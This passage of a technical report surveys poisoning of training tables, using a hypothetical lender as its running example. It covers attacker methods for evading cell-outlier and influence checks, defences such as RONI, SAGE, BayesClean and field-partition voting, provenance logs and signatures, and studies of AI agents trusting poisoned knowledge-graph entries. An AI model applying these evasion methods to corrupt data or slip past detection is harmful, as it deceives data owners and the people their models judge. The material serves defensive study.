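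Many estimators are orthogonally equivariant, meaning that rotating the data rotates the estimate in the same way. For any estimator of the centre with this property, the breakdown value for data with d columns is at most about 1/d, or 5% for 20 columns and 1% for 100. This is because an attacker can move all the records onto a distant flat surface by changing one cell per row, and the estimated centre then has to lie on that surface too. Taking the median of each column separately avoids the problem, because a median doesn't break down until about half of its column is wrong.

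Arbitrarily large values would fail a range check, so a careful attacker has to make do with smaller ones. Their effects still add up across columns. If an attacker replaces 1% of a bell-shaped column's cells, all of them below the median, with values above it, the median rises by about 0.025 standard deviations. Doing the same in d columns moves the centre by

0.025 × √d standard deviations,

which is 0.25 for 100 columns. Computer scientists call this kind of damage coordinate-level corruption. The error grows with the number of columns even though the share of altered cells stays the same. Links between columns can reduce it if the owner uses them to repair cells before calculating the centre.

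Correlations are harder to protect because nobody can estimate them one column at a time. Hubert and colleagues describe cellMCD, a method by Raymaekers and Rousseeuw that looks for altered cells and estimates the correlations together. It searches for the set of trusted cells that minimises

−2 log L + Σⱼ qⱼ × (number of flagged cells in column j),

where L measures how well a bell-curve model fits the trusted cells. Without the second term, the method could keep improving the fit by flagging more cells. The constants qⱼ set the price of each flag. CellMCD alternates between updating the flags and re-estimating the model, and by default it must trust at least 75% of every column.

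DDC looks for unusual cells in the same way whatever model the owner will train afterwards. Hubert and colleagues expect that methods which search while fitting a model will find harmful cells more accurately, because a cell's influence depends on the model.

### When an attacker chooses the values

According to *Handling cellwise outliers by sparse regression and robust covariance* (2019), most statistical research on wrong cells assumes that they occur independently. The paper's simulations also include outliers whose values depend on which cells are wrong. This is closer to an attack, in which someone chooses both which cells to alter and what values to put in them.

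Changing linked fields together helps an attacker evade DDC, as it does with the Mahalanobis distance. If the loan amount and the instalment both rise by two standard deviations, DDC uses the instalment to predict a rise of 1.9 standard deviations in the amount. The remaining gap of 0.1 is only about a third of its typical size, so DDC flags neither cell. StingRay has a similar effect because it chooses base records close to the target.

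An attacker can also keep each change just below the limit. If other fields explain 90% of a field's variation, a change of 0.7 standard deviations would not trigger a flag, but the attacker would then need to alter more records.

More accurate methods only partly solve this problem, because they still can't detect an altered value that agrees with their prediction. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* reports that cellHandler, when its assumptions hold, finds complex outliers more accurately than DDC, though it is slower.

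### Testing what each record does to the model

Another kind of check measures a record's effect on the model instead of examining its values. RONI ("reject on negative impact"), originally a defence for spam filters, trains models with and without each record and rejects records that lower performance by more than a set amount. The standard version needs a sizeable set of clean test records, so Suciu and colleagues built a version that doesn't. It starts with a lenient threshold and gradually tightens it.

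RONI measures general performance, which a targeted attack barely changes. Suciu and colleagues therefore developed targeted RONI, for an owner who already knows about one wrong prediction and wants to find its cause. The defence draws many small subsets of the training records and keeps only those that train a model to classify the target correctly. It then adds one suspect record to each subset, retrains the models, and rejects the record if the share of models that now misclassify the target exceeds a threshold. The subsets must be small because a single record would have too little influence to measure in a large one.

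Both versions can miss records that cause harm only as a group. In the naive Bayes example, the clean model gives one of B's applicants an 88% probability of default. Adding a single altered loan lowers this to 83%, and the lender would still turn the applicant down. The full attack lowers it to 26.9%, which reverses the decision, and removing any one of the 38 altered loans raises it only to 27.4%. Testing the loans one at a time would therefore not identify any of them as harmful.

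Suciu and colleagues tested both defences against StingRay, along with micromodels, a defence that trains separate models on different time periods and uses their votes to identify suspicious training records. This defence relies on the attack being short enough to affect only a few of the periods. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each defence reversed. The number in brackets is the model's remaining performance relative to the clean model, where 1 means no loss.

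| Model | Altered records per attack | RONI | Targeted RONI | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detector | 77 | 0% (0.98) | 15% (0.98) | rejected all records |
| Exploit predictor | 7 | 0% (0.97) | 40% (0.67) | 0% (0.33) |
| Data breach predictor | 18 | too slow | 20% (0.96) | 55% (0.91) |

The malware figures cover only 97 successful attacks, because RONI did not finish in time on the others. None of the defences was usable for the image classifier. Both forms of RONI would have required training more than 50,000 networks for each threshold, and micromodels need reliable dates, which the images lacked. A lender with 200,000 loans would have to train at least 200,000 models to use RONI.

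Targeted RONI did best on the exploit predictor, where each attack used only seven altered records on average, so each one had a larger effect. Suciu and colleagues give this as one reason for the result, along with the attacker's limited control over the fields. But the repair also reduced the model's performance by a third. An attacker could respond to this defense by spreading the effect over more records.

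Targeted RONI also requires the lender to know that a prediction was wrong, which it may not learn for months or years.

### Searching for records like the known ones

Investigators who have traced one wrong prediction may be able to confirm a few altered records by hand. *SAGE* describes a way to use these confirmed records to find the rest. Many older defences require 100 to 1,000 examples that are certain to be clean, and can fail if one of them is poisoned. SAGE's standard setup needs only 22 examples, with 20 clean images (two from each of ten classes) and two poisoned ones.

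A neural network converts every image into a list of numbers so that similar images receive similar lists. Because 22 examples are far too few to train such a network, it learns from a separate collection of images in 100 classes. SAGE then compares each remaining training image with the verified examples. Every example has a weight of

w = exp(τ × similarity),

where similarity is at most 1 and the constant τ determines how much the closest examples dominate. The image's score is the total weight of the poisoned examples divided by the total weight of all examples, and SAGE removes the image if its score is at least 0.5.

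Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples, 0.6 to the two clean ones from its own class and 0.2 to the other 18. The score is about 0.95, so SAGE removes the image. If its similarity were instead 0.6 to the poisoned examples and 0.7 to the clean ones from its class, the score would be about 0.26 and SAGE would keep it.

In the main tests, 500 of 50,000 training images were poisoned. Against three attacks on single targets, each at three strengths, SAGE found between 480 and 500 of the poisoned images on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total. It cut the attacks' success rate from between 15% and 100% of trials without a defence to at most 5%. A competing defence, EPIC, also reached 5% in one setting but discarded about 20,000 images, compared with about 900 for SAGE. Models trained on SAGE's cleaned data lost 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points of accuracy.

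SAGE did less well against four backdoor attacks, whose success rates fell from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On a larger image collection, it found only about half of the poison, but the attack success rate dropped from 30% to 10%. SAGE also removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images by mistake when the researchers picked its clean examples at random instead of evenly across the classes.

All of these tests used images with true labels, and the paper says that other kinds of data would need separate evaluation. The method may not transfer well to tables. A network trained on one image collection can be useful for another because photographs have much in common, but a lender's columns may have no counterpart in any public table. An altered loan would also probably be more similar to its base record than to the other altered loans, with which it may share only a broker code that B's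 genuine loans also have.

The paper acknowledges that an attacker could make the poisoned examples more varied, which would somewhat weaken each one's effect, but it doesn't test this. StingRay's records are already varied in this way. The lender could still use the basic idea without a neural network. If staff confirmed that two repaid loans had the wrong broker code, they could check the documents for every other repaid loan from that broker.

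### Attackers who trade damage for disguise

Some models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a category. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* describes an attack on these models in which the attacker decides how much damage to give up for a lower risk of detection. The attacker maximises

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk.

The damage is the model's average squared error on clean records. The attacker cares only about damage when α is 1 and mostly about staying hidden when α is 0.1.

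The risk depends on the gap e between a poisoned record's value and the clean model's prediction. With σ as the typical size of that gap among genuine records, the risk of a single record is proportional to

(e² − σ²)².

This is zero if the record lies exactly σ above or below its prediction. If genuine gaps follow a bell curve, about a third of genuine records are further than σ from their predictions, so such a record doesn't stand out much. It also does little damage by itself. If 20% of the records lay σ above their predictions and were otherwise typical, the model's predictions would rise by about 0.2σ.

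The attacker starts with copies of genuine records, but may then change every field, not just a few, as well as the value to be predicted. The experiments used four datasets, including interest rates from the loan platform Lending Club, with up to 45% of the training records poisoned.

Three existing defences usually made predictions worse than no defence when attackers mostly wanted to stay hidden. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model on the records with the smallest errors. When enough of the data is poisoned, the model shifts towards the poisoned records, and TRIM starts to discard unpoisoned records instead. In an artificial example, TRIM began to fail when about 24% of the records were poisoned, even though it was given the exact number to remove.

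The results may exaggerate the harm at low levels of poisoning. Some defences discard a fixed share of the records, and the researchers set that share at 40% regardless of how much of the data was poisoned. Discarding so much genuine data could well do harm by itself.

BayesClean, the study's own defence, doesn't need an estimate of how many records are poisoned. It fits a linear model that supplies a margin of uncertainty with each prediction:

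variance of the prediction = noise in the data + uncertainty about the model's weights.

BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 standard deviations of their prediction, marks those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection and rejects the rest. In the experiments, it also removed the records marked for inspection. Poisoned records that disagree with the genuine ones increase the estimated noise, which widens the margin for accepting records.

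BayesClean did better than most of the other defences once more than 20% to 30% of the records were poisoned, including when the attacker tried to stay hidden. When fewer records were poisoned and the attacker cared only about damage, it did about as well as the others. DUTI, which relies on a small set of trusted records, also did well on three of the four datasets.

If genuine values follow a bell curve, only 38% of them lie within 0.5 standard deviations of the prediction, so the narrow limit would make the lender discard more than 120,000 of its 200,000 loan records. The published formula differs from this description because it adds the margin to the prediction and compares the absolute value of that sum with the absolute value of the record. With a prediction of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, it would reject a record of −2, which is presumably unintended.

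BayesClean is strongest against attacks about a thousand times the size of the one on broker B. With 38 altered loans in 200,000, or 0.019%, the estimated noise would hardly change.

### Letting groups of fields vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that a prediction can't change as long as the attacker stays within stated limits, so the owner doesn't have to find the altered records. In feature partition aggregation, which Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed in 2023, the limit is on the number of altered fields. The owner divides the columns into separate groups, trains one submodel on each group and lets them vote. An altered field can influence only the submodel that uses it.

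Suppose the lender divides its 20 fields into five groups of four, and the submodels vote four to one that an applicant will default. An attacker who changes broker codes can influence only the submodel that uses the broker field. In the worst case, this submodel changes its vote and the result becomes three to two, still for default. The attacker would have to alter fields in at least two groups to reverse the decision.

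In general, if the winning answer has a votes and the other has b, changes in r groups can't reverse the result as long as

2r < a − b.

A vote of five to nothing therefore withstands changes in any two groups, four to one withstands changes in any one, and three to two withstands none. The guarantee is the same whether an attacker changes 38 broker codes or 38,000. Deep Partition Aggregation divides records, rather than fields, among the submodels, so the same 38 changes could affect dozens of votes.

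The guarantee can also cover backdoors, because fields the attacker changes in a new application count towards the same limit. A trigger made of three fields can affect three votes if the fields are in different groups, but only one if they are in the same group.

StingRay could get around the limit by altering different fields in different records. Copying two randomly chosen values into each of 38 loans makes 76 changes across 20 fields, which almost certainly affect all five groups. Every submodel then trains on some false values, even though each loan contains only two. False labels also affect every submodel, because they all learn from the same labels. If the attacker inserts altered loans instead of overwriting existing ones, every submodel receives additional rows, which a limit on altered fields doesn't cover.

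The defence therefore works best when the attacker can write to only a few columns. The lender could put all the fields that brokers supply, such as broker code and loan purpose, into one group and the credit bureau's data into another. A dishonest broker would then control one vote. Suciu and colleagues make a related recommendation, to take features from unrelated sources.

Splitting the fields among submodels lowers accuracy because no submodel uses the whole record. If income and loan amount are in different groups, no submodel can detect that a loan is too large for the applicant's income. The vote also ignores how strong each submodel's evidence is. In the naive Bayes example, the broker code was strong evidence that B's applicant would default, while the other fields together slightly favoured repayment. If each of the four groups without the broker code leans towards repayment, the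 vote is four to one for repayment. The lender would then approve the loan even without an attack, and the guarantee would apply to that wrong decision.

Using more groups allows stronger guarantees but weakens each submodel. With 20 groups of one field each, a unanimous vote would withstand changes to any nine fields, but each submodel would have to judge applicants by a single field. The lender can measure this trade-off by trying different numbers of groups on loans with known outcomes and counting how many predictions are both correct and guaranteed.

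## How altered records get in and how the source exposes them

The fields an attacker can change in a table depend largely on how the attacker reaches it. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE, lists two routes, through the supply chain or after gaining access to the owner's system. Attackers can also use public submission channels, which require neither a dishonest supplier nor a break-in.

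### Three routes into a table

On a public channel, the attacker is an ordinary user who uploads files, rates films or posts tweets. Lan and colleagues got harmless apps falsely labelled as malicious by uploading them to VirusTotal. In each app, they hid a known malicious file of between 22 and 4,505 bytes in a folder that common malware detectors ignore when extracting features. On average, about 20 antivirus engines then flagged each app. In the basic version of this attack, the app's features stay the same and only the label is false, so the record has no altered fields. When such apps made up 1% of the training data, the detectors' performance fell by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms.

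The second route is through suppliers. A lender receives application data from brokers and scores from a credit bureau, and it can't see how either produced the values. Some web datasets are only lists of addresses, and each user downloads the content later. An attacker who takes over an address before then can replace the content with something the dataset's makers never saw. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS catalogue, includes poisoning of such web-scale datasets among its case studies.

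The third route is write access, which an attacker may have as an employee or get by stealing an account. The attacker can then overwrite records that passed every check when they arrived.

### The VirusTotal case

The documented case closest to altered records involved the public route. keithmanville (2020) described it in *added VirusTotal case-study*, for the forerunner of the ATLAS catalogue. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that typically locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had uploaded many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time.

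The samples contained equivalent text strings, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. McAfee's researchers found that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many variants. Some of the variants didn't run, yet several antivirus companies began to classify them as the same ransomware.

The evidence therefore covers the mass upload and the labels. keithmanville also states that the variants poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to recognise this ransomware, but doesn't name a model, report measurements on one, or establish that anyone trained on the files. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats McAfee's findings without adding such evidence. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* lists the attacker as unknown.

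Lan and colleagues aim their attack at detectors whose developers use VirusTotal's results as labels, not at the antivirus companies' main engines. They explicitly don't assume that the companies train those engines on whatever people upload, and it would be a mistake to assume so.

The variants also fit the definition of an altered record only loosely. At 74% similarity, two files differ in about a quarter of their code, which is far more than a few fields. The variants' matching strings and compile times and the sudden rise in submissions made them easier to connect than records altered from different base records would have been.

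Other documented cases are even less similar. MITRE describes the attack on Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users exploited its "repeat after me" function to make it repeat racist language, and it later used such language unprompted with other people. They wrote these messages themselves rather than altering genuine records. The security company Trend Micro submitted a case to ATLAS in which someone poisoned a model stored in a cloud container, a package of software that runs on a remote server. That case concerns the infrastructure around models rather than small changes to records.

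None of these cases shows an attacker changing a model's predictions by altering a few fields in a table. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an owner has little reason to look for one when the model's accuracy and the data checks seem normal.

### Why a record cannot prove itself

Suppose a lender's record lists broker B as the source of a loan. The loan may have come through B, or it may have come through broker F and a clerk later changed the code to B. If the stored record is identical in both cases, any check that reads only the record must accept both or reject both.

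The same limit applies when the check also uses the rest of the table T, because c(x, T) is the same for both histories whenever they leave the same table. Statistical checks can show that a value is impossible or unlikely, but a plausible value is true only if it matches the event the record describes. To find out whether it does, the lender needs evidence of the event from another source.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) demonstrates this with an artificial record of how an item in a dataset got its label. Three people had labelled the item and split two to one. A model suggested the minority's label, and a reviewer chose the final label by applying a written policy. Brandes then made a false version in which everyone agreed, by changing the dissenting vote and the model's suggestion, removing a statement of remaining uncertainty and describing the decision as unanimous. The two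 versions differed in 15 values, including the record's identifier.

The false record passed all four of Brandes's automatic checks:

- The structure check tests whether the record has the required sections and data types.
- The profile check tests whether it has the fields required for its kind of decision.
- The content check tests whether the fields that should explain the decision contain anything.
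- The coherence check tests nine relationships, such as whether all the evidence dates from before the decision.

These checks are stricter than a simple schema. In a separate test, they rejected all 164 records in which Brandes had planted a defect, while the schema check alone rejected 51. The checks caught every defect partly by design, because Brandes wrote both the checks and the defects.

The false record had no such defect. According to Brandes, comparing it with the annotation platform's log, which the reviewer did not write, could expose it. Brandes did not make that comparison, and the record was artificial, so the example supports the logical argument but doesn't measure how often logs expose false records in practice.

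Brandes also found untrue values in a small sample of real records. Online platforms in the EU must publish statements of reasons when they restrict content. In one of 25 such statements, the platform explained that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of its decision so that it could upload the form. A format check would accept that date. It was recognizable as false only because of the explanation, which an attacker would leave out.

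### Hashes and signatures

The hashes used to find exact duplicates can also reveal edits, because changing any value in a record changes its hash. A lender could hash each loan when the record arrives, store the hash where the attacker can't edit it, and hash the loan again before training. Comparing the two hashes would find all 38 loans that the attacker moved to B, although each looks normal. It would also flag every honest correction, so the lender would need to check the changed loans against a list of approved edits. A single hash for the whole table would show only that something had changed.

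A digital signature links a hash to its sender. The credit bureau signs the hash of its file with a secret key, and the lender uses the matching public key to confirm that this key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since. The signature does not show that the file was accurate when the bureau signed it. If broker B misstates the purpose of a loan and then signs the application, the signature is still valid. If a clerk changes 38 broker codes in the afternoon and the lender signs the table at night, the table will pass the check with the false codes in it.

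The same limit applies to data from the web. If a dataset's makers publish hashes along with the web addresses, users can detect content that someone has replaced since, but not content that was already false when the makers calculated the hashes.

### Change logs

An append-only log keeps every entry and only allows new ones. For each edit to the table, it can store the old value, the new value, the time and the account. Each entry can also include the hash of the previous one:

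hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

where H is the hash function. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of all the entries after it. The lender has to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, because an attacker with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain.

The log would still contain the original broker codes for the 38 loans, which the attacker had overwritten in the table. A search for changes to the broker field of repaid loans would return all 38. It would also find the 19 swaps of broker codes that leave every column's statistics unchanged, because each swap still takes two edits.

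The log shows which account made an edit but not who was using it, so changes made with a stolen password appear under the owner's name. If the attacker inserted an altered copy as a new record, the log has no earlier value for it. The log also misses edits that bypass the logging software. Brandes cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that a log written only by the party under investigation can't establish that nothing is missing, even if nobody has tampered with its entries.

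Insiders as well as outside attackers can alter records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who had falsified records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A change log would record both changes, but comparing the table from before and after the audit period would show no difference.

### Going back to the source

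Hashes and logs help find changed values, but the lender still has to decide which values are true. It could check the signed loan contract or the record of commission payments to brokers. If the lender paid broker F for a loan that now carries code B, one of the two records is wrong.

Where such a source is digital, a program can compare all 200,000 loans with it. Where the evidence is on paper, the lender may have to check a sample. If it picks n of N loans at random, the chance of including at least one of m altered records is approximately

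1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ.

With 38 altered loans in 200,000, a sample of 1,000 has only a 17% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, staff would have to check about 15,000 loans.

Sampling within each broker's loans works much better. B now has 80 loans, 38 of them false, so a random sample of five has a 96% chance of including at least one false loan. A lender with 300 brokers would need 1,500 comparisons to check five loans from each. But the attacker could have altered another field, so the lender may need similar samples for loan purpose or region.

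The comparison fails if the attacker also controls the source. A clerk who can edit both the loan table and the commission payments can make them agree. If a broker lied on the original application, comparing the table with that application only confirms that the lender copied the lie correctly. The lender would then have to ask the borrower or use another independent source.

Restricting write access makes records harder to alter. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program can change only what its work requires, which reduces the attacker's leverage in the FAIL model. A clerk may need to correct current applications but rarely has a reason to change the broker code of a loan repaid years ago. The lender could make that field read-only for closed loans and require a second employee to approve exceptions. This also limits the damage from a stolen account, but it does not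 check whether the values that authorised people enter are true.

### Keeping the link to a source

The lender can compare records with their source only if it still knows where each one came from. Data preparation often removes this information when it merges files and converts them for training. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a system that preserves it for individual records, mainly to find a person's contributions when that person asks for their removal.

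OriginBlame hashes each training record and links it to the relevant sections of the source, and links those sections to their authors. Xue tested how much data an owner would have to delete from a set of 10,000 Wikipedia records if a contributor withdrew. For one contributor, who had worked on 99 records, the owner would have to delete all 10,000 without links for individual records, but only those 99 with them. An owner who discovered a dishonest supplier could use the same links to list everything that supplier had provided.

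The table shows the measured overhead of adding OriginBlame to two common tools for preparing training data, Hugging Face Datasets and Datatrove. The storage figures are for Datatrove.

| Data | Slowdown, Hugging Face | Slowdown, Datatrove | Storage compared with no tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Wikipedia pages | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.33 times |
| 10,000 Wikipedia pages | 2.5% | 19.0% | 1.29 times |
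| 100,000 Wikipedia pages | 1.3% | 13.4% | 1.24 times |
| 219,555 Wikipedia pages | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1.23 times |
| 1,000 Linux source files | about 0% | 25.9% | 1.06 times |
| 10,000 Linux source files | about 0% | 41.2% | 1.02 times |

Xue attributes the larger slowdowns on Linux files to their small size. The tools process them quickly, so tracking takes up a larger share of the total time. The tests used text and program code, so the slowdown for a table of loans could be different.

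OriginBlame passes on authorship information without verifying it, so if the lender's system attributes a false record to the credit bureau, OriginBlame preserves that attribution. It also can't add missing origins to an existing dataset, and it links the final record to its source without documenting the steps in between.

Its method for handling edited records could even disguise an attack. When a record's hash no longer matches, an optional function finds the most similar old record and assigns its sources to the edited one. In tests where 10% of the text records were edited, 5% deleted and 5% added, exact and similar matches together recovered 96% to 98% of the links. This is useful after honest corrections. But an altered loan also closely resembles its base record, so it would probably inherit the genuine source, and the false broker code would appear to come from there. When a record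 matches only by similarity, a lender should therefore check it against the source before accepting the link.

### When an earlier version is not enough

Showing someone an earlier version of a record doesn't guarantee that they will recognise a false change. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, studied this with AI agents, language models that can use tools to look up information. The agents consulted a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them, with about 42 million entries describing a company's software. They read this data while answering questions, and nobody trained a model on the altered entries.

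In the test most similar to an altered-record attack, the attacker changed three properties of an existing program function. The new values falsely indicated that the function handled database queries safely, followed a recognised security standard and had passed a review by the security team. The function was real, and its entry had a genuine origin.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues ran about 30 trials with each of three models. When the agents received only the current version, all three models trusted the false properties every time. When they also received the earlier version, the trust rate fell to 96.6% in one model and stayed at 100% in the other two. The models treated the change as a normal software update. The earlier version did help with invented functions, because the agents could see that those functions were missing from it.

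A lender's staff could make the same mistake. If a broker code changes from F to B, the old value shows that someone edited the field, but the edit could be a correction. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest checking such changes against a linked system. For software, a genuine security improvement should come with a matching change in the program code. They have not tested this on altered properties.

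One experiment tested whether agents would trust an invented function in a knowledge graph. When the graph was their only tool, all three models trusted the function every time. When the agents could also search the source code, where the function didn't exist, trust fell to 0% in two models and 25% in the third. Each model had at most ten valid trials, and the source code clearly contradicted the graph. An altered property may leave less obvious contradictions.

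The wording of the question also mattered. In another test with an invented function, the models trusted the function every time when asked directly whether a security risk had been dealt with, but only 3% to 55% of the time when asked for a general analysis, so the high figures may not apply to every use of such agents. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

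Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend read-only access as the first line of defence. It prevents an attacker from changing the graph through the agents' own tool, whichever model the agents use. An attacker could still use other routes, including the software that fills the graph. Signed information about each entry's origin could help with those, but the researchers have proposed it without testing it.

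### Guidance and law

Official guidance includes many of these controls. In their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as particularly hard to defend against. They suggest restricting access to training data, cleaning and validating the data, documenting its origin, and confirming its integrity. Their guidance is voluntary.

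Alparslan argues that access control, traceability and validation must also cover the rows that a tabular foundation model reads when it makes a prediction. Each prediction would have to be traceable, because an attacker can delete a false row after using it. The risk of being traced may also deter people with legitimate access.

In the EU, Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data. It doesn't prescribe hashes, logs or any other technique. The article's general security requirement concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties, which may not include a clerk who misuses valid access, but its sentence on data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker must be.

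The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 15(5) would therefore normally cover the hypothetical lender's model but not a film recommender. Article 10 also requires suitable practices for managing training data, including attention to how the data were collected and where they came from.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
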